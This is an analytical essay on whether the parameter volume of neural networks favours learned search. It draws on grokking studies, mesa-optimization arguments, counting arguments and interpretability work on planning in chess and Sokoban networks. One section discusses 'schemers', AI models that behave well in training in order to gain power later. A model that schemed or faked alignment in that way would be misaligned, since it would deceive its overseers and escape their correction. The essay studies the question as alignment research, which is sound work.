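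Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage of generalizing solutions much as the stored-labels argument does. They cite work on grokking which found that only a sparse part of the network carries out the general solution, while memorization uses a dense part. The parameters outside the sparse part can vary freely, which gives the general solution more volume. This is a plausible reading of their measurements, but they didn't count the free parameters.

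Weight decay may still have influenced this experiment through the range of weights it allowed. To keep the volumes finite, the researchers confined each layer's weights to a fixed range, chosen to cover the values reached in normal training, which used strong weight decay. Low cross-entropy loss also requires large outputs, and within a limited range of weights, an efficient circuit in the sense of Varma and colleagues has more ways to produce them. The measured advantage could therefore come from both free parameters and efficient use of weight, and the experiment can't separate the two.

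In a second set of measurements, the weight norm was fixed at exactly 30, a value at which grokking largely disappears. Severe memorization was then impossible, and AdamW's networks did almost as well as the settings with the largest volume. Limiting the weight norm can evidently produce much of the effect that volume has elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues also built an optimizer, WanD, that looks for high-volume solutions using noise and a record of the training losses it has visited. It has no weight decay and no limit on the weight norm. On addition modulo 67, it generalized after about 2,000 steps, roughly as fast as AdamW, and with almost no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. The norm kept rising and ended at about 175, so generalization on this task requires neither weight decay nor a small norm. But WanD doesn't sample parameter space evenly, so its success is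 only indirect evidence about volume. It was also sensitive to its settings and became unstable near generalization.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026), a follow-up, tries to separate the effect of volume from the effects of weight norm and test accuracy. It compares a high-volume network with one trained by AdamW, where both are under the same constraint on weight norm and both reach 100% test accuracy. It reports that the high-volume network is less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training. The two networks had different training losses, about 0.37 and 0.14, which may account for some of the difference in forgetting.

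The best evidence in these measurements on whether parameters have to be scarce comes from comparing three network widths at the fixed norm of 30. Even the narrowest transformer had over 10,000 parameters for about 2,240 training examples, and the widest was four times as wide. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between width and the advantage of high-volume solutions, whereas their group's earlier results on other tasks showed a larger advantage in narrower networks.

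## Does parameter volume by itself favour networks that search?

In the stored-labels calculation, the solution with the most volume is the one that fixes the fewest parameters. For many tasks that might be search, since one short procedure can replace a long list of decisions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger, Joar Skalse and three co-authors, uses this idea to argue that ordinary training may produce mesa-optimizers:

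1. Some tasks require a complex policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for every situation.
2. Training tends to favour learned algorithms of low complexity.
3. Search is a compressed version of a complex policy, because the network only has to encode how to look for good actions, not the actions themselves.
4. Other things equal, training therefore favours search.

Their example is a single maze. A network that stores the route has to encode every turn, whereas a procedure that solves any maze has a fixed length. Suppose the route passes 10,000 junctions with two choices each, so the list of turns takes 10,000 bits, and a search procedure takes 5,000 bits (both numbers are invented). The search procedure is then shorter, even if the network is only ever given that one maze, but with 1,000 junctions the list would be shorter.

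Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest in games like chess and Go, where positions vary enormously but one strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb, works in all of them. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules already give perfect play, so search adds little.

They also argue that varied environments favour search. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training supplies P bits of selection in total, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It takes f(x) of those bits to build a network that can do x bits of selection itself while it runs, and training spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. Each situation then gets

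(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. One more bit of internal search adds 1 to this total and takes away f′(x)/N, where f′(x) is the number of extra training bits needed to build it. Search therefore pays when N is larger than f′(x). If each further bit of internal search takes 1,000 bits to build, training should favour search once there are more than 1,000 kinds of situation.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. If training resembled random sampling, f(x) would be roughly the search procedure's description length in parameters. Both arguments therefore depend on how many bits it takes to specify a search procedure in a network's parameters.

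In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger and colleagues say little about whether parameter volume favours networks that search, or about the parameter-function map. They name explicit penalties, limited network size and the architecture itself as possible sources of a simplicity bias. For the architecture, they cite in one sentence the finding by Valle Pérez and colleagues that networks tend to fit simple functions even without regularization. They think that a training method that looked for the shortest source code might well find a mesa-optimizer, but they consider this less clear for realistic methods.

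The citation doesn't establish step 2, which is about the algorithms inside random networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured only which functions those networks compute.

### The same moves from different mechanisms

A network could play tic-tac-toe by searching every continuation of the game, or by applying rules such as "complete a line if you can". If both methods break ties the same way, they choose the same move in every position and so compute the same function f. P(f) adds up the volume of all parameter settings that produce those moves, whether by search, rules, or some other method. If P(f) is 2^−1000, searching networks could account for nearly all of that volume or only a trillionth of it.

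Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he defines an optimizer by its internals because he wants to ask how likely training is to produce one, and the biases of training act on the internals. A definition based on behaviour would make that question harder to answer. If parameters are sampled at random instead, the likelihood of each kind of implementation depends on the volume of parameter space it occupies.

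The measured bias may not help search, even when search and rules give different answers on new inputs and P(f) can therefore rank them. Closing one passage in a maze can change the whole route, and moving one pawn can change the best move in chess. Functions that solve these problems are sensitive to small changes in the input, while random ReLU networks and transformers favour functions of low sensitivity. A maze solver is simple in that it has a short program, but the coding bound is only an upper limit and doesn't guarantee that functions with short programs have a large volume.

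### What a search has to contain

A search has to predict the consequences of each candidate before it can score them. The prediction is often the largest part of the search, because it has to include the rules of the environment. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a searching network can work out some features of its environment while it runs, so it doesn't have to store them. But the procedure for working them out also takes parameters.

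Suppose one full step of search takes 5,000 bits of parameters, the search needs eight steps, and a set of heuristics that fits the training data equally well takes 20,000 bits. If the network can run the same weights eight times, the whole search takes about 5,000 bits, plus a little to control the loop, so it has about 2^15,000 times the volume of the heuristics. If each step needs its own copy in a separate layer, the search takes 40,000 bits, and the heuristics have 2^20,000 times its volume.

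| Steps of search | Bits with reuse | Bits without reuse | More volume without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | search |
| 4 | 5,000 | 20,000 | equal |
| 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 | heuristics |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | heuristics |

These numbers are invented, but the reversal doesn't depend on their exact values. Without reuse, every step of search needs more parameters, so a deep enough search always needs more than a fixed set of heuristics.

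A network may need a model of consequences for some other purpose, such as predicting its next input. Suppose that model accounts for 3,500 of the 5,000 bits. With reuse, search then adds only 1,500 bits. Without reuse, it adds 36,500, because later layers can't run a model stored in an earlier one.

A cruder set of heuristics might take only 3,000 bits to specify but leave 0.1 bits per training example unexplained. Its total would be lower than that of the 5,000-bit search until there were 20,000 examples. The 20,000-bit heuristics may also be imperfect. If they leave 0.001 bits per example unexplained, even the 40,000-bit search takes fewer bits in total after 20 million examples. So enough varied data can favour search without any reuse, provided the heuristics keep failing on new cases and the search doesn't.

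### Which networks can reuse a step?

A fully connected feedforward network uses each weight once per input, so it has to pay for every step separately.

Transformers and convolutional networks apply the same weights at many positions in parallel, so they can evaluate many candidates at once with one set of weights. The next step of the search has to happen in the next layer, which has its own weights. Looking more steps ahead therefore takes more distinct weights than considering more options at once.

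A recurrent network can reuse a search step because it applies the same weights repeatedly to its own earlier results. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect memory to favour mesa-optimizers, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation.

A language model that writes out its reasoning can also reuse a learned step many times, because it produces every token with the same weights and takes the tokens it has already written as input. The output of its last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token, so each intermediate result has to fit into text.

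Even if an architecture can reuse weights, its prior may not favour solutions that do. *From SLT to AIT* describes Bushnaq's time-limited learner over programs, which penalises a program for its length but not for the number of steps it takes, as long as it finishes within the time limit. If recurrent networks and step-by-step transformers had a prior like this, it would penalise a long search no more than a short one. Bushnaq's conjecture is unproven, so it is still unclear whether they have such a prior.

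In a feedforward network, by contrast, the total description length is roughly the length of one step's description multiplied by the number of steps. Parameter volume then penalizes procedures that take many steps, as well as those whose steps take long descriptions.

Bushnaq made a similar point in an online discussion of *Neural Redshift*. He expects training to favour general algorithms, including mesa-optimizers, over memorized answers that fail on new data. But he says the bias towards low learning coefficients seems to combine a preference for short programs with a preference for fast ones.

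Another participant read the same paper as evidence against mesa-optimizers, arguing that if networks generalize best when the complexity they are biased towards matches the target's, then search has no special advantage on a target that doesn't itself involve search. Bushnaq replied that the architecture only has to favour simpler fits over more complex ones. I think he is right on this question, because the training data exclude every function that doesn't fit, and parameter volume ranks the rest. But his point doesn't establish whether search or heuristics take up more volume.

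Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them, because a system with little time to run does better with heuristics worked out in advance. They also conjecture, speculatively, that the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. If volume in feedforward networks tracks circuit size, as the example without reuse suggests, this conjecture counts against their argument from compression.

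### Does a fixed amount of computation rule out search?

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* goes further and argues that modern training doesn't favour search in general. Human programmers look for the shortest program that solves a problem, which is usually some form of search when computing time is unlimited. Training instead adjusts the parameters of a computation of fixed size, so any operation used to compare candidates can't be used for a better direct policy.

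The post allows for exceptions such as randomized mazes, where search could be favoured because there may be no shortcuts for heuristics to exploit. It also distinguishes search from control. A thermostat compares the current temperature with a target and acts on the difference, but it never generates and scores alternatives. Training could produce elaborate controllers of this kind without producing search.

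John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that efficient search involves very little enumeration. A general problem solver can first solve an easier version of a problem and use the answer to guide its search on the full one. He also argued that many problems are recursive, so a search can solve them by calling itself on smaller parts. The post's author accepted both points as caveats, but noted that recursive structure helps mainly in recurrent networks, which is also what we would expect from the reuse example.

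This dispute is partly about what "search" means. Wentworth counts any general method that takes in an objective and returns a good solution, whereas the post's definition requires evaluating many candidates. A network could learn to search in Wentworth's sense without resembling a brute-force planner. Anyone measuring the parameter volume of networks that search would first have to choose a definition.

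The comments on the post also question the link between volume and short descriptions. Suppose the whole network is one square matrix. Matrices that can't be inverted are simpler in a sense, but a random matrix is almost always invertible, so volume doesn't always favour simpler functions. A single matrix is a poor model of an overparameterized network, though, because each function has only one parameter setting, and the volume argument relies on some functions having many.

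A related objection is that if volume favoured short descriptions, we should be able to shrink large language models ten- to a hundredfold, but performance drops sharply after about a twofold reduction, according to an informal estimate for models of the GPT-3 era. One reply was that if half the directions in parameter space are free, the volume is already enormous. The free directions may also be combinations of many parameters, so deleting individual parameters wouldn't reveal them.

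### Counting functions or counting parameters?

Arguments about search often lead to arguments about goals, because a mesa-optimizer needs an objective to score its candidates. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) asks whether training might produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well during training as a way to gain power later. A counting argument suggests that it might. Very many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Training should therefore usually produce schemers, unless something else favours non-schemers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

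*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with a parody about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has over 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on nearly every other pair. By the same reasoning, training should almost always produce a network that fails on new problems, but networks do learn to generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat every possibility as equally likely just because we know no reason to prefer one.

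Hubinger responded that the parody counts functions, whereas the counting arguments he endorses are about parameter settings. He agrees that they fail when applied to functions. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. The line is only one function, and countless others fit the points but do something arbitrary elsewhere. By the padding argument, however, countless programs implement the line too.

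The same correction explains generalization, and Hubinger is right about what to count. But it makes the counting argument much harder to carry out, because we can't compare parameter settings by intuition as we can lists of goals. We have to estimate how many bits each kind of network fixes. Belrose answered that counting arguments over parameters, programs or circuits are all much weaker than the original. Another critic observed that nobody knows enough about parameter settings to count them. Hubinger said that he usually reasons with the most realistic prior he can, such as one that favours small circuits or fast programs. As the reuse example shows, deep search can be less likely under those priors.

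A result from the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay illustrates the difference. In a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in about 2% of training levels fixed this. Astronomically many functions fit the changed training levels and still fail on other levels, so counting functions gives no reason to expect such a small change to work. The result makes sense if functions that go to the coin take up much more parameter volume than the others that fit the training levels, although the optimizer could also be responsible.

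### How much does a simpler goal save?

Carlsmith treats simplicity as a separate argument from counting and distinguishes three meanings of the word. An algorithm can be simple because its code would be short in a language such as Python, or because it uses few of the network's parameters. In the third sense, which is trivial, a hypothesis is simple just because it is likely. Belrose and Pope make the same complaint about arguments that switch between description length and probability.

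The complaint applies to volume too. By definition, solutions with a short description length in parameters take up more of the parameter space. The claim that volume favours search is therefore informative only if procedures with short code also fix few parameters. Belrose doubts this connection, and would be "shocked" if networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. The evidence from small Boolean networks doesn't support so strong a view, since the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. But those experiments measured the complexity of outputs, so they don't show that networks that search fix few parameters.

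Carlsmith also estimates how many parameters training could save by selecting a schemer with a simpler goal. Such a network already has concepts like "honesty" in its model of the world, so its goal only needs to point to one of them. If there are 2^50 concepts, an efficient system can point to an average one with at most 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion, which he considers very small.

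A saving of 50 bits is small if what matters is how much of the network's capacity it frees for other uses. Carlsmith finds freed capacity the most convincing explanation of why training favours simplicity. But the same saving multiplies parameter volume by 2^50, or about 10^15, regardless of the network's size.

Volume might still not favour schemers, because other differences of a few dozen bits matter just as much. Carlsmith notes that a schemer may need extra parameters to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect. If that took 100 bits, the schemer's volume would be smaller by a factor of 2^50 overall. Nobody can currently estimate such differences to within 100 bits, so we can't use volume to tell which kind of goal a searching network would have.

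### Networks that learned to plan

Hubinger and colleagues regarded mesa-optimization as a problem for future systems. The closest existing cases they knew of were recurrent networks that adapted to new tasks without retraining. Since then, researchers have looked inside trained networks for signs of planning.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network is a transformer that can choose a move in a single pass, without the full program's tree search. The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a slightly different position and measured how its choice changed. Activations on the square where a later move would end had an unusually large effect on the current move. A small classifier given the network's activations could also identify the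 best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

This is evidence of look-ahead, which is only part of search. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and didn't test whether the network compared alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the same network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. The behaviour varied greatly between positions.

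The chess network has separate weights in each layer, so it can't repeat a step by reusing the same weights in later layers. Some look-ahead can evidently develop without such reuse. Perhaps a few steps of look-ahead constrain the parameters less than the heuristics they replace, or perhaps training produces them because they improve play, even though such networks take up little volume.

The evidence is more detailed for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent convolutional network that had learned from rewards alone, with no built-in planner. They could read from its activations the directions in which it would later move and push boxes. When they edited these internal plans, the network's actions changed to match. During training,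 the plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation before a move. Its planning resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets in parallel.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), explains part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Certain channels in the network's memory store future moves for each square, and small filters extend these paths one square at a time. When a path is blocked, negative values at the obstacle travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it. The network applies the same filters at every square and time step, so it reuses one small set of weights many times, as in the version of the invented example that needs fewer weights.

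*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that looping optimization algorithms should generally be hard for gradient descent to find. It acknowledges that simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems do learn a variant of gradient descent, but doesn't treat this as a refutation.

These studies show that training can produce look-ahead and, in Sokoban, something close to search, but they don't show that parameter volume was the cause. Training rewards winning games and solving puzzles, and planning helps a network do both. An optimizer could find planning networks even if they made up a tiny share of the networks that perform equally well.

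### An experiment to separate volume from training

To find out whether volume is responsible, we would have to look for search in networks that fit a planning task without gradient training:

1. Choose a very small task, such as finding the first move of a shortest path through a tiny grid. Make sure that both search and heuristics can fit the training examples.
2. Build two networks that perform the same number of steps. One runs a single block of weights eight times, and the other has eight separate blocks.
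3. Sample both kinds of network at random from the settings that fit the examples. Guess and check would work for a handful of examples, and the random walk used by Pakman and colleagues might work for a few hundred.
4. Train more copies of both networks on the same examples with gradient descent, and stop when they fit equally well.
5. Test every network for search. As in the Sokoban studies, look for an internal plan, edit it, and check whether the action follows. Also check whether the network predicts and compares more than one option.

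The last step would probably be the hardest, because a randomly sampled network might search in a way that no existing probe can detect. A test that works only on trained networks would bias the result. The researchers could calibrate the test on networks with hand-built search or hand-built heuristics, including pairs that give the same answers on every grid.

If searching networks were common among the trained copies but rare among the sampled ones, the optimizer would be mostly responsible for the trained networks' tendency to search. If they were about as common in both groups, volume would be enough to explain that tendency. The two designs would also test the role of reuse. With separate blocks, each extra step the task requires should make searching networks rarer among the sampled ones, whereas with a single repeated block, extra steps should make little difference.
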